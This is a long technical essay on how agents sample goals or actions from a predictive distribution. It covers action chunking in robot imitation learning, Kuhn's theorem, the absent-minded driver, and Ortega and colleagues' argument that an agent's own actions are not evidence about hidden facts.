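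Chunking can improve results substantially. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict 20 actions and varied how many the robot executed. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, moving from single actions to the best chunk length raised the success rate from 68.9 to 89.2 per cent. On Tool Hang, a harder task from another benchmark, the rate rose from 28.0 to 75.2 per cent.

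Lazzati and colleagues, however, attribute most of the benefit to using slightly old observations and combining predictions made at different times, rather than to steadiness. In one test, the robot chose at random at every step how old an observation to use, then took the action the network had predicted from that observation for the present moment. This breaks up the chunks, yet the robot succeeded on 93.6 per cent of attempts on Libero-90 and 71.8 per cent on Tool Hang.

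Their result is weaker evidence about switching between plans, because their networks had learned few ways to do a task and so had few to switch between. The result is also limited to robots that act 15 to 20 times a second. At 50 to 60 actions a second, consistency did matter, and grouping actions into blocks of five improved performance significantly.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, observed switching directly. In a simulated kitchen, a robot approached a light switch, abruptly turned towards a knob and collided with it. In another task, a robot jittered between pushing a block to the right and moving round to push it upward until time ran out. The networks controlling the robots received only the last two camera frames, which often did not show what the robot had been doing. When the researchers trained the networks on scripted demonstrations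 that depended only on what was visible in those frames, the robots did best when they took a new observation after every action.

Several methods are designed to keep the robot steady while it still reacts. Liu and colleagues have the robot sample many possible action sequences at each step and favour those close to its previous choice. This improved two existing systems by more than 32 per cent in relative terms. *Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control* (2026) describes a faster approach that generates each new sequence from a starting point near the previous sequence. Zeng and colleagues object that such methods inherently make a robot less reactive, because they tie new actions to old ones.

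Their own remedy was to give the network a longer memory. They tested it on two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag, and ran 20 trials for each setting.

| Task | Frames the network sees | 2 actions per chunk | 4 actions per chunk | 8 actions per chunk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
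| Paper slip | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper slip | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |

The robot did best with the longest chunks when given two frames and with the shortest when given eight. Twenty trials are too few to show that 90 per cent is better than 75, but the same reversal appeared in both tasks, and shorter chunks also worked better with a longer memory in four simulated tasks. In a simulated furniture-assembly task with 1,000 demonstrations, the best settings with a long memory and short chunks succeeded 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 90.6 per cent for the best setting with two frames.

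With 12 frames of memory, the success rate with two-action chunks fell to 75 per cent on both real tasks, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the extra data that a longer memory requires. They did not separately test demonstrators who simply prefer different methods, like the left-handers and right-handers. But a network that sees enough of the recent past can often tell which movement the robot has already begun, so the robot can sample again at every step and still continue that movement.

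## What sampling from the predictive distribution amounts to

A program that samples each action from the predictive distribution never draws a goal, but its behaviour can match either sampling rule exactly. If its own past actions change the weights in the average, the program behaves like an agent that drew one goal at the start and kept it. If they don't, it behaves like an agent that redraws its goal before every action.

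### The factorisation

The result assumes that the goal hypotheses differ only in the actions they recommend. They all predict the same response from the world to each action, so nothing the agent observes favours one goal over another. In the corridor, this is true until the agent reaches an end.

Let h_t be the history just before action t. An agent that samples once per episode draws goal g with probability w(g) and then takes each action with probability π_g(a_t | h_t). The probability that it takes the actions a_1 to a_T, given the world's responses, is

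P(a_1, …, a_T) = Σ_g w(g) Π_t π_g(a_t | h_t)

where Π_t multiplies over the steps. This is the joint predictive distribution. A complete formula would also include the probability of each observation, but by assumption that factor is the same for every goal, so it comes outside the sum and doesn't affect the argument.

Now let S_t be the same sum, cut off after t actions:

S_t = Σ_g w(g) π_g(a_1 | h_1) × … × π_g(a_t | h_t)

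with S_0 = 1. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the steps before it. The conditional probability of action a_t is therefore S_t / S_{t−1}. To see what this ratio contains, define updated weights

w(g | h_t) = w(g) π_g(a_1 | h_1) × … × π_g(a_{t−1} | h_{t−1}) / S_{t−1}

This is Bayes' rule with the agent's own actions as the data. Each goal's weight rises or falls according to how probable that goal made the actions the agent has already taken. Substituting these weights into the ratio gives

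S_t / S_{t−1} = Σ_g w(g | h_t) π_g(a_t | h_t)

The right-hand side is the predictive distribution for the next action, computed with the updated weights. A program that samples from it at every step produces the whole sequence with probability

(S_1 / S_0) × (S_2 / S_1) × … × (S_T / S_{T−1}) = S_T

because each numerator cancels the next denominator. S_T is the probability of the same sequence under per-episode sampling. The equality holds for every sequence, so an observer who sees only the actions cannot tell the program from the agent with a fixed goal, however many episodes there are to compare. The ratio has no value when S_{t−1} is zero, but the program never reaches such a history through its own choices.

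The mathematics only establishes what follows if the agent treats its own actions as evidence about its goal. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent in general should not do this.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) uses the two-policy version of this formula in a program that learns poker. The program has to play an average of the strategies it has used so far. When it averages their action probabilities, the weights must vary with the situation, because a strategy that nearly always folds early hardly ever reaches the last round of betting and should count for little there. Each strategy is therefore weighted by the probability that its own earlier actions would have led to the present situation. The result is one step-by-step strategy that plays exactly as if the program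 had drawn an old strategy at the start of each game.

### A fresh draw that changes nothing

Suppose the program's first step in the corridor is to the right. The policy for L never steps right, so the weight of R becomes

(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

Every later look-up gives "right" a probability of 1, and the agent walks straight to +10. The probability of ten steps to the right is ½ × 1⁹ = ½, compared with 1 in 1,024 when the weights stay fixed.

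An agent could also draw a new goal from these updated weights before every move. From the second move on, it would draw R every time. The random walk described earlier therefore came from the fixed weights, not from redrawing alone. When the weights include its past actions, the agent needs ten moves to reach an end whether it redraws at every step, every ten steps or never.

The corridor is an extreme case because a single step settles the goal. If the policy for R instead steps right with probability 0.9 and the policy for L steps right with probability 0.1, the evidence builds up gradually.

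| Moves so far | Updated weight of R | Next step right, updated weights | Next step right, fixed weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Right, right | 0.988 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| Right, left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that draws a new goal at every step, and updates the goal weights after each step, takes three steps to the right with probability 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 0.365. An agent that draws one goal and keeps it has the same probability of taking those steps, ½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 0.365. If the agent draws a new goal at every step but the weights stay fixed, the probability is 0.125.

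In this version, an agent that redraws its goal from the updated weights sometimes changes it. After one step to the right, it still draws L one time in ten. Its goals might be R, L, R, while an agent that samples once per episode would have R, R, R. The two agents' moves have the same probabilities, so only someone who could look inside the agents would find a difference.

The agent may redraw at any time, as long as the decision to redraw doesn't depend on which goal it currently holds. Suppose the agent in the corridor redraws once whenever its first draw is L. It will then set out with R in three-quarters of episodes, although the weights are equal and each draw is fair. Similarly, the proof for Lazy-PSRL failed because the length of an interval could depend on which model was true.

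### Joint and marginal predictions

Per-decision sampling with fixed weights gives a sequence of actions the probability

Π_t Σ_g w(g) π_g(a_t | h_t)

while per-episode sampling gives it

Σ_g w(g) Π_t π_g(a_t | h_t)

The formulas contain the same terms and differ only in whether the agent averages over goals at each step or over whole courses of action. In the original corridor, the policies ignore the agent's position, so under the upper formula the agent samples each move independently from its marginal distribution, the probabilities for that move alone. The lower formula is the joint distribution.

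*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the distinction with two agents that predict coin tosses. The first believes that the coin comes up heads with probability 2/3 on each toss. The second believes that the coin always gives the same result, which is heads with probability 2/3 and tails with probability 1/3. Both agents assign tails a probability of 1/3 on any single toss. For ten tails in a row, the first agent's probability is 1/3¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049, while the second's is still 1/3. If heads is a step to the right and tails a step to the left, these are also the probabilities of taking ten steps to the left when R has a weight of 2/3 and the goal is sampled at every decision or once per episode, respectively.

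So no test of single actions can identify the rule. A tester could record the fourth move of a million episodes in the corridor and find the same proportions for an agent that wanders and an agent that walks straight. To distinguish the two agents, the tester would have to record at least two moves from the same episode.

The difference also affects decisions, as Wen and colleagues show with a service that recommends two films to a customer of unknown taste. Half of all customers love film 1 and dislike film 2, and the other half feel the opposite. A random customer enjoys film 3 with probability 0.62, and likewise film 4, compared with 0.5 for each of films 1 and 2. If the service ranks the films one at a time, it recommends 3 and 4, and about 13 per cent of customers enjoy neither. If it recommends 1 and 2, almost every customer enjoys one of them. The service can't work out this advantage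 from the probabilities for individual films, because it depends on how a customer's reactions to the two films are correlated.

In their bandit example of exploration, all but one of K levers pay out at random on half of pulls. The remaining, special lever either always pays or never pays, with equal probability. The chance of a payout on the next pull is one half for every lever, so an agent that knows only the marginal probabilities has no reason to prefer one, and it needs on average a number of pulls proportional to K to find the special lever. An agent that knows the joint probabilities knows that two pulls of the special lever must give the same result, so it tries that lever first and learns from one pull whether it always or never pays.

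How much this matters in trained systems is less clear. Wen and colleagues cite work by Wang and others, also from 2021, which found that joint scores add little to marginal ones in practice. But *The Neural Testbed*, a benchmark published the same year, compared common deep-learning methods on a simple synthetic problem and found clear differences when it scored them on ten predictions jointly, even between some methods with similar marginal scores. The results may differ partly because the tasks do. When the data leave little doubt about the hidden variable, the joint distribution adds little, and the same holds for an agent that puts almost all its weight on one goal.

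Sampling one action at a time can still draw from the joint distribution, provided each action's probabilities are conditional on all the earlier actions rather than marginal. The program in the corridor samples this way. Wen and colleagues prove a related result for an agent that predicts a stream of data and keeps only a summary of the past. If its one-step predictions are nearly perfect from some point on, its summary must contain nearly all the information in the past data about the joint distribution of future data.

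### Settling on a goal without favouring one

Updating on one's own actions leaves the expected weight of each goal unchanged. A step to the right raises the weight of R and makes another step to the right more likely, but this feedback doesn't favour whichever goal is ahead, so a goal with a weight of 0.6 doesn't end up winning nearly every time.

Suppose the agent is at history h and goal g has weight w(g | h). The agent takes action a with probability p(a | h), and the weight of g then becomes w(g | h) π_g(a | h) / p(a | h). The average of the new weight over the possible actions is

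Σ_a p(a | h) × w(g | h) π_g(a | h) / p(a | h) = w(g | h) Σ_a π_g(a | h) = w(g | h)

since the probabilities of a policy's actions add up to 1. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The weight can move a long way in a single episode, but rises and falls balance on average.

In the earlier example, one goal had a weight of 0.7 and its policy always went left, while the other goal's policy went left with probability 0.2. The agent goes left with probability 0.76, and doing so raises the first goal's weight to 0.7/0.76, or about 0.92. It goes right with probability 0.24, and the weight then falls to zero. The average weight after the action is 0.76 × (0.7/0.76) + 0.24 × 0 = 0.7, the same as before the action.

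If the policies keep recommending noticeably different actions, the weight of one goal approaches 1 as the episode goes on and the others approach 0. Because each weight's average across episodes can't change, the probability that a goal's weight approaches 1 must equal its original weight. A goal that starts with a weight of 1 per cent therefore ends up with nearly all the weight in 1 per cent of episodes. The probability that its weight ever reaches one half, even temporarily, is at most 0.01/0.5, or 2 per cent, since otherwise stopping each episode when that happened would give an average weight above 0.01. The weights don't change where the policies agree. In the T-shaped corridor, both weights would stay at one half while the agent climbed the stem, and its first step past the junction would determine which goal it pursued.

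An urn combines reinforcement and fairness in the same way. It starts with one black ball and one white. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Early draws have a large effect, and the share of black balls soon settles near some value, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The urn behaves exactly like a coin whose unknown bias was drawn uniformly at the start, although the procedure includes no such draw.

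Statisticians use this fact to sample from a posterior. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) describes a procedure called predictive resampling, which repeatedly draws an imaginary data point from the predictive distribution and updates the distribution as if the point were real. By a theorem of Joseph Doob's, this is identical in the limit to drawing the hidden parameter from its posterior. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) traces the argument to Doob's 1949 work and states that it requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their probability. The factorisation for actions doesn't need this condition, because it uses whole histories in the order they occur.

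Thompson sampling can use the same procedure. In *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), a sequence model, a network trained to predict the next item in a series, fills in the outcomes that the agent has not yet observed. It generates them one at a time, using the outcomes it has already generated as input. The agent then picks the action that looks best in the completed record. This record serves as the sampled hypothesis, though no step draws one explicitly. An imperfect model gives an imperfect draw, and *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) proves that the error depends on how much worse the model predicts than the ideal one. The generated outcomes are imaginary and the agent uses them only to choose a real action, whereas in the corridor the actions themselves settle the goal.

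The balance requires the agent to sample from the unaltered predictive distribution. If R has a weight of 0.6 and the agent always takes the most probable action, it steps right in every episode, the weight of R rises to 1, and the agent never pursues L, which it should pursue in 40 per cent of episodes. The effect is smaller if the agent squares the probabilities and rescales them before it draws. It then steps right with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69 per cent, and keeps going right after that. In either case the agent is as steady as one that samples once per episode, but it no longer chooses goals in proportion to their weights.

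### Kuhn's theorem

Game theorists have known the factorisation since 1953, when Harold Kuhn proved a theorem about two ways of playing at random. A player with a mixed strategy draws a plan before the game, with an action for every situation that might arise, and follows it. A player with a behaviour strategy draws an action in each situation when it arises, independently of the other draws. The two strategies are equivalent if they reach every point in the game with the same probability, whatever the other players do. According to the summary of the theorem in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025), every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy if and only if the game has perfect recall.

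Perfect recall means, in Kuhn's words, that the rules allow each player "to remember everything she knew at previous moves and all of her choices". Drawing a goal once per episode is a mixed strategy if the policies are deterministic, and sampling an action from p(a | h) at each step is a behaviour strategy. The draws at each step can be independent because the history determines which probabilities the player uses.

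The proof has the same structure as the one for goals. In each situation, Foo and Schipper set the probability of action a to

(total probability of the plans that could have led here and now take a) / (total probability of the plans that could have led here)

A plan either fits the player's past choices or doesn't, so updating removes the plans that don't fit. The predictive probability of a choice is therefore a fraction: the prior probability of the plans that fit the past choices and also make this one, divided by the prior probability of all the plans that fit the past choices. Multiplying these fractions along a path through the game cancels everything except the prior probability of the plans that follow the whole path.

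The theorem is useful to game theorists largely because it lets them specify a strategy with fewer numbers. A player with ten situations and two actions in each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete plans, so a mixed strategy takes 1,023 numbers to specify, while a behaviour strategy takes ten. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) points to this reduction and restates the theorem as saying that the two kinds of strategy give the same set of possible outcome probabilities whenever the game has perfect recall.

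Foo and Schipper add that memory has to be accurate as well as complete. They study players who are unaware of some possible moves and may therefore be wrong about how they reached their current position. In one example, a player draws one of two plans with equal probability, either a followed by a′ or b followed by b′. Another player then makes a move that the first player doesn't know exists. This puts the first player, who hasn't moved yet, in a situation he can explain only by supposing that he has already played b. If he is following a plan, he plays a′ half the time. If he chooses step by step, he has to play b′ whenever he believes he has played b, since otherwise he would sometimes follow b with a′ in games where he really did play b. So no behaviour strategy matches the mixed strategy of drawing a plan at the start.

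A simple equivalent in the corridor would be to carry the agent one position to the right before its first move and record this as the agent's own step. An agent with a drawn goal would still go to −10 half the time, but the program that reads the record would infer that its goal was R and always go to +10.

### A junction with two doors

An agent doesn't always need a full record of its actions, because its surroundings may preserve enough of that information. Suppose the agent in the corridor remembers nothing and sees only its current position. At +3, it can infer that it has been pursuing R, since an agent pursuing L would never be there, so it can give R a weight of 1 and keep going right. Seeing its position is also enough with the unreliable policies, because the weights depend only on how many more steps the agent has taken to the right than to the left, which equals its position.

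The record can also disappear. Suppose an agent starts at a fork between a red corridor and a blue one, which meet again at a junction. The red corridor contains a red key and the blue corridor a blue key, and the agent picks up whichever it passes. At the junction are a red door and a blue door, each of which opens only with the key of its own colour. The two goals are to leave by the red door and to leave by the blue door. Each has a weight of one half, and the policy for each goal first takes the corridor of the same colour as its door.

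An agent that draws a goal at the fork and keeps it always has the right key. An agent that remembers which corridor it took also always has the right key, because its updated weights leave only one goal at the junction. But if the agent sees only its location, the junction looks the same whichever way it came, so its weights are back at one half and it picks a door at random.

| | Keeps one goal, or remembers its corridor | Sees only its location |
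| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the red corridor | 50% | 50% |
| Tries the red door | 50% | 50% |
| Takes the red corridor and tries the red door | 50% | 25% |
| Has the right key | 100% | 50% |

The forgetful agent visits each place and takes each action as often as the committed one, but it fails in half of its episodes. The two agents differ only in which actions they combine within an episode.

The frequencies match because of a general result in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022). Under mild conditions, any policy, even one that uses memory, has a memoryless counterpart that visits each state and takes each action there as often, on average, as the original does. The result also covers an agent that draws a policy at the start of each episode. In each state, the counterpart chooses actions with the original policy's probabilities, averaged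 over all visits to that state.

The paper's example has a single state and two actions, one that repeats the state and one that ends the episode. The original policy repeats the state a fixed number of times and then stops. If that number is nine and there is no discounting, the memoryless counterpart stops with probability 1/10 at every step. It also repeats the state nine times on average, but exactly nine times in only about 4 per cent of episodes.

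Laroche and colleagues also prove that the two policies earn the same average reward, assuming that each reward depends only on the current state and action. The junction doesn't contradict this result, because the reward at the red door depends on which key the agent is carrying, and the assumption fails if the state leaves that out. If the state includes the key, the theorem applies, and the memoryless counterpart always tries the matching door. It can see which key it is holding, so it doesn't need to remember its goal or its route.

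Without such a clue, it matters again when the agent draws its goal. An agent that redraws its goal at the junction fails half the time, while one that keeps its original goal succeeds, because the stored goal preserves the missing information from the fork to the doors. An agent can therefore act consistently by remembering either the goal it drew or enough of its actions to infer one.

### The absent-minded driver

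In the junction example, forgetting puts an agent that chooses step by step at a disadvantage. Forgetting can also give such an agent an advantage. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives a well-known example, in which a driver plans a journey home along a motorway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. The second leads home and is worth 4. A driver who passes both reaches a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look identical, and at either one the driver will not remember whether they have already passed another.

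The driver has to do the same thing whenever the situation looks the same, so only two plans are available: "always exit", which earns 0, and "never exit", which earns 1. Neither plan takes the driver home, so drawing one of them in the bar and following it can't either. Drawing gives an average of the two payoffs, which can't be more than 1.

Now suppose that the driver makes a fresh random choice at each exit and drives on with probability q. The driver gets home by driving on once and then exiting, which has probability q(1 − q), and reaches the motel with probability q². The average payoff is

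4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q²

Flipping a fair coin at each exit gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The best choice is to continue with probability q = 2/3, which gives 4/3. Out of nine journeys, the driver then ends up on average in the disastrous area three times, at home twice and at the motel four times.

The same comparison works for goals. If "turn off" has a weight of 1/3 and "drive on" a weight of 2/3, an agent that draws one of them for the whole journey earns 2/3 on average, half of what it would earn by drawing again at each exit. The factorisation can't make the two rules equivalent here, because to update the weights at the second exit, the agent would have to remember driving past the first, and it has forgotten that.

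Piccione and Rubinstein use "absentmindedness" for this kind of forgetting, in which a single journey can pass through what looks like the same situation more than once. They also prove a result from a 1957 paper by Isbell, that a behaviour strategy can beat every fixed plan only in problems with this kind of forgetting. At the junction, the agent forgets which corridor it took but never mistakes the junction for the fork. Choosing at random in both places is therefore no better than the best fixed plan, which is to take the red corridor and try the red door. Random choice helps the driver because it allows different actions at two exits that the driver can't tell apart.

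The example provoked a long dispute about what the driver should do on reaching an exit. The driver planned to exit with probability 1/3, but knows that this exit might be the second. By Piccione and Rubinstein's figures, the probability that it is the first is 0.6, and a driver who uses that figure to recalculate for the rest of the journey would now prefer to exit with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ but are not inconsistent. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reviewed the responses in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* and found that most of the proposed solutions kept the original plan of exiting with probability 1/3. Another solution, described by Lipman, has the driver exit with probability 5/9, which earns only about 1.19 on average.

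None of this affects how the two rules compare when the driver is planning at the bar. Choosing randomly at each exit earns at most 4/3 on average, while drawing once between complete plans earns at most 1. A driver who could tell the two exits apart would need neither rule and would pass the first exit, take the second and earn 4 every night.

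## Whether an agent's own actions are evidence about its goal

A program that samples from the predictive distribution keeps to one goal only if it counts its own past actions as evidence about that goal. Ortega and colleagues object that an agent's action can't reveal a fact the agent didn't know when it acted. They call it self-delusion when an agent draws a false conclusion about the world from its own actions.

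### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two closed boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. An agent builds a model from many records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew beforehand.

The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert acts, each box has a probability of ½. If the expert then opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

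P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

and the model correctly predicts a prize. This is the same calculation that raised the weight of R to 1 after a single step to the right in the corridor.

Now the agent has to open a box itself, without being told where the prize is. It samples a box from the model, with a probability of ½ for each. If it then applies the formula above to its own choice, it becomes certain of finding the prize, whichever box it picked, even though half the time it will find the frog.

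The remedy is to treat the action as an intervention, written do(a). An intervention is an action set from outside the model, so it carries no evidence about anything that came before it. If the agent opens box 1 with probability q wherever the prize is, the calculation becomes

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = (½ × q) / (½ × q + ½ × q) = ½

and the agent correctly expects a prize half the time. It still learns from what it finds, since a frog in box 1 means that the prize is in box 2. As Ortega and colleagues put it, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". Conditioning and intervening give the same answer if the agent can see where the prize is, because its choice then has nothing left to reveal.

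### The control rule and a five-armed bandit

Applying this at every step gives the Bayesian control rule, which uses observations, but never the agent's actions, to update the weights. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, motivate it with a statistician who fits a model to some data and then uses the model to simulate more. She would never refit the model with the simulated data included, because those data reflect only what the model already assumed. The same reasoning applies to an agent that samples its actions from a model.

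They tested the rule on two mirror-image hypotheses. Under one, the right policy outputs a 1 with probability 0.9, and the world also produces a 1 with probability 0.6. Under the other, these are the probabilities of a 0. An agent that conditioned on its actions settled on the correct hypothesis in some runs and the wrong one in others, while an agent that followed the control rule always found the correct one. The first agent could go wrong because an action changes the odds between the hypotheses by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and an observation changes them by only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so one action outweighs five observations.

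Ortega and colleagues give a fuller demonstration with a bandit that has five arms, the usual name for its levers. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The agent has an exact model of all this but doesn't know which arm is best. It made three runs of 20 pulls under each rule, with these results:

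| Treatment of past actions | Pulls of the best arm, first ten | Pulls of the best arm, last ten | Arm pulled most often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditioning | 0 | 0 | A wrong arm, 19 times |
| Conditioning | 7 | 10 | The best arm, 17 times |
| Conditioning | 1 | 0 | A wrong arm, 14 times |
| Intervening | 5 | 9 | The best arm, 14 times |
| Intervening | 0 | 8 | The best arm, 8 times |
| Intervening | 4 | 8 | The best arm, 12 times |

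When the agent conditioned on its own actions, it got stuck on a wrong arm in two runs out of three. When it treated them as interventions, it tried several arms and then mostly pulled the best one. Since the expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time, a perfect imitator would average six pulls of the best arm in ten, so the eights and nines in the table are partly luck.

Three runs are too few to show how often the agent locks on to a wrong arm, but the size of its updates explains why it does. When the agent conditions on its own actions, pulling an arm multiplies the odds that that arm is the best, rather than any particular other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A payout then triples those odds and a failure to pay divides them by 3, so even a losing pull doubles them overall. The table gives the weight of an arm after the agent's first pull, starting from 0.2.

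| | The arm pays | The arm doesn't pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditioning | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Intervening | 0.43 | 0.08 |

An agent that has become sure of a wrong arm pulls it about six times as often as the best one, and each of those pulls strengthens its belief, whatever the result. In the third run, the agent's last five pulls produced no reward, and four of them were of the same wrong arm.

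Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, found the same pattern when they ran the bandit themselves. They also describe a car that learns from human drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down when there is ice. The car lacks the forecast, so if it conditions on its actions, it can infer from its own high speed that there is no ice. The delusion is worst when the expert's choices depend strongly on the hidden fact and the world's responses reveal little about it. It is small when the responses are informative, because they supply most of the evidence under either rule.

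A network that learns only to predict an expert's next action from recordings will condition on its own earlier actions, because the earlier actions in a recording are evidence of what the expert knew. To teach it to intervene instead, Ortega and colleagues let the network act during training. After each action, an expert who knows the hidden fact names the action they would have taken. The network chose its own actions without knowing that fact, so it learns not to treat them as evidence. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) suggests training on recordings first, because learning the structure of the task takes a lot of data, and then removing the delusion that the network's own actions are evidence, which takes much less. Vuorio and colleagues' method doesn't need an expert to be available during training. Their network learns to recognise the hidden fact from the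 world's responses while it explores, and then applies this to the recordings.

The intervening agent in the bandit is in effect using Thompson sampling with a new draw at every step. This does no harm in a bandit, but in the corridor, where the agent observes nothing useful on the way, it produces the random walk.

*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* proves that the control rule converges on the right policy under two conditions. The evidence against each wrong hypothesis must not vary too much from run to run, and hypotheses that the agent can't tell apart while following the right policy must recommend the same actions. The proof relies on the true hypothesis always having at least some minimum chance of being drawn, so that the agent will sooner or later follow that hypothesis's policy for any given number of steps in a row. To walk straight to the end of the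 corridor, the agent must draw the same hypothesis ten times in a row, so convergence can be very slow.

### A fact or a choice

An agent's own goal need not be the same kind of fact as the position of the prize, the best arm or the ice on the road. The expert knew those facts and the agent doesn't. They were fixed before the agent acted, and its beliefs about them can be wrong.

Suppose a robot has learned to paint fences from recordings of human painters. Half of the painters painted all ten planks red and half painted all ten blue, each choosing the colour at random. Either colour is acceptable, as long as the whole fence matches. A robot that conditions on its actions picks a colour at random for the first plank, then gives that colour a weight of 1 and finishes the fence in it. Under the control rule, the robot picks a colour at random for every plank, because nothing it sees while painting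 bears on the choice of colour, so it paints a fence in a single colour once in 512 attempts on average.

After one red plank, the robot that conditions on its own actions correctly predicts that the other nine will be red. Its weight of 1 on "red" describes what it is about to do, and its own behaviour makes the prediction true. The agent that opened box 1 was equally confident, but about something its choice could not affect.

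Ortega and colleagues' framework allows for this because, as they point out, the effect of an intervention depends on the order of causes. If opening a box came first and determined where the prize was, then do(open 1) would justify certainty that the prize was in box 1. Painting the first plank is like this if the robot has not chosen a colour beforehand, since it settles the colour of the rest. If the robot instead drew a colour at the start and stored it, that colour caused it to paint the first plank red, so the plank is good evidence of what it drew. In both cases conditioning gives the right answer and only makes the robot consistent.

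In a second version of the example, each painter in the recordings was following the instructions of the fence's owner, and half of the owners wanted red. The robot's new owner has a strong colour preference but hasn't told the robot what it is. The recordings, the model and its weights are the same as before. After painting one plank red, a robot that conditions on its own actions is certain that the owner wants red, but it is wrong half the time.

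This mistake affects what the robot does next. Suppose a fence in the right colour is worth 1 and any other fence is worth 0. After the first plank, the robot can telephone the owner, which subtracts 0.1, and there is no penalty for repainting the plank.

| Treatment of the first plank | Expected value without calling, as the robot sees it | Expected value if it calls | Decision | Actual average |
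| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditioning | 1 | 0.9 | Doesn't call | 0.5 |
| Intervening | 0.5 or less | 0.9 | Calls | 0.9 |

The robot can't learn from the recordings which situation it is in, because the fences look the same whether the painters chose the colours on a whim or followed instructions. Ortega and colleagues conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions".

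The control rule does worse, however, if the owner has no telephone. A robot that conditions on its own actions still paints the whole fence the right colour half the time, while one that follows the control rule does so once in 1,024 attempts, and nearly all of its fences are a mixture that no owner wanted. The robot does best if it paints the whole fence one colour but remains unsure that the colour is right.

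An agent that samples once per episode does this. It stores "red" as its draw and acts on it, but its weights for what the owner wants stay at one half until the owner responds. The delusion comes from using a single set of weights both to remember which course of action the agent has begun and to record what it believes about the world. An agent with only one set can limit the damage by discarding the evidence from its own actions at the end of each episode. Otherwise the robot would start the same owner's next fence in red, still certain that the owner wants red, even if the owner had said nothing about the first fence.

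The two goals in CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, can be read as a fact about what the developers intended or as a prediction of what the agent will do. An agent that ran past the coin could correctly predict from that action that it would keep running to the end, but it would be wrong to conclude that the developers wanted it to reach the end.

### What updates the weights

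The factorisation in the previous section assumed that all the goal hypotheses predict the same observations. Without that assumption, an agent has two possible sources of evidence within an episode. Let P_g(o_t | h_t, a_t) be the probability of observation o_t if hypothesis g is true. If the agent uses both sources, the weight of g after a given history is proportional to

w(g) × Π_t π_g(a_t | h_t) × Π_t P_g(o_t | h_t, a_t)

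The first product is the evidence from the agent's actions and the second is the evidence from its observations. The agent can keep both products, leave out either one, or leave out both, which gives four rules.

The table applies them to a corridor with a reward at one end, but the agent doesn't know which end. An episode lasts 30 moves and continues if the agent reaches the empty end. Each policy has a tiny chance of stepping the wrong way, so an action never reduces a weight to exactly zero.

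| Evidence within the episode | Rule | Typical behaviour in the corridor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither actions nor observations | Per-decision sampling with fixed weights | Wanders, and keeps wandering even after finding an empty end |
| Actions only | Per-episode sampling | Walks to one end and stays there, even if it is empty |
| Observations only | Bayesian control rule | Wanders until it reaches an end, then knows where the reward is |
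| Actions and observations | Ordinary predictive distribution | Walks to one end and, if it is empty, turns round and walks to the other |

Using only the agent's actions as evidence still matches per-episode sampling exactly, even though the hypotheses now predict different observations. The world's responses depend on which hypothesis is true, not on which one the agent drew, so their probabilities are the same for every possible draw and cancel.

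To infer which goal an agent drew, one should look only at its actions, for the reason just given. Because the agent drew that goal without knowing which hypothesis is true, one should infer the hypothesis from the observations alone. Both kinds of evidence should be used together when an informed expert is acting, since the same fact then affects both the expert's choices and how the world responds. The ordinary predictive distribution is therefore the right forecast of an expert, but it misleads an agent that acts in the expert's place without the expert's knowledge.

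In this corridor it nevertheless works best of the four. The agent finds the reward after about 10 moves or about 30. By +9 it is almost certain that the reward is at +10, although the real chance is one half. The delusion does no harm because the agent commits to one end, and if that end is empty, a single observation corrects the belief.

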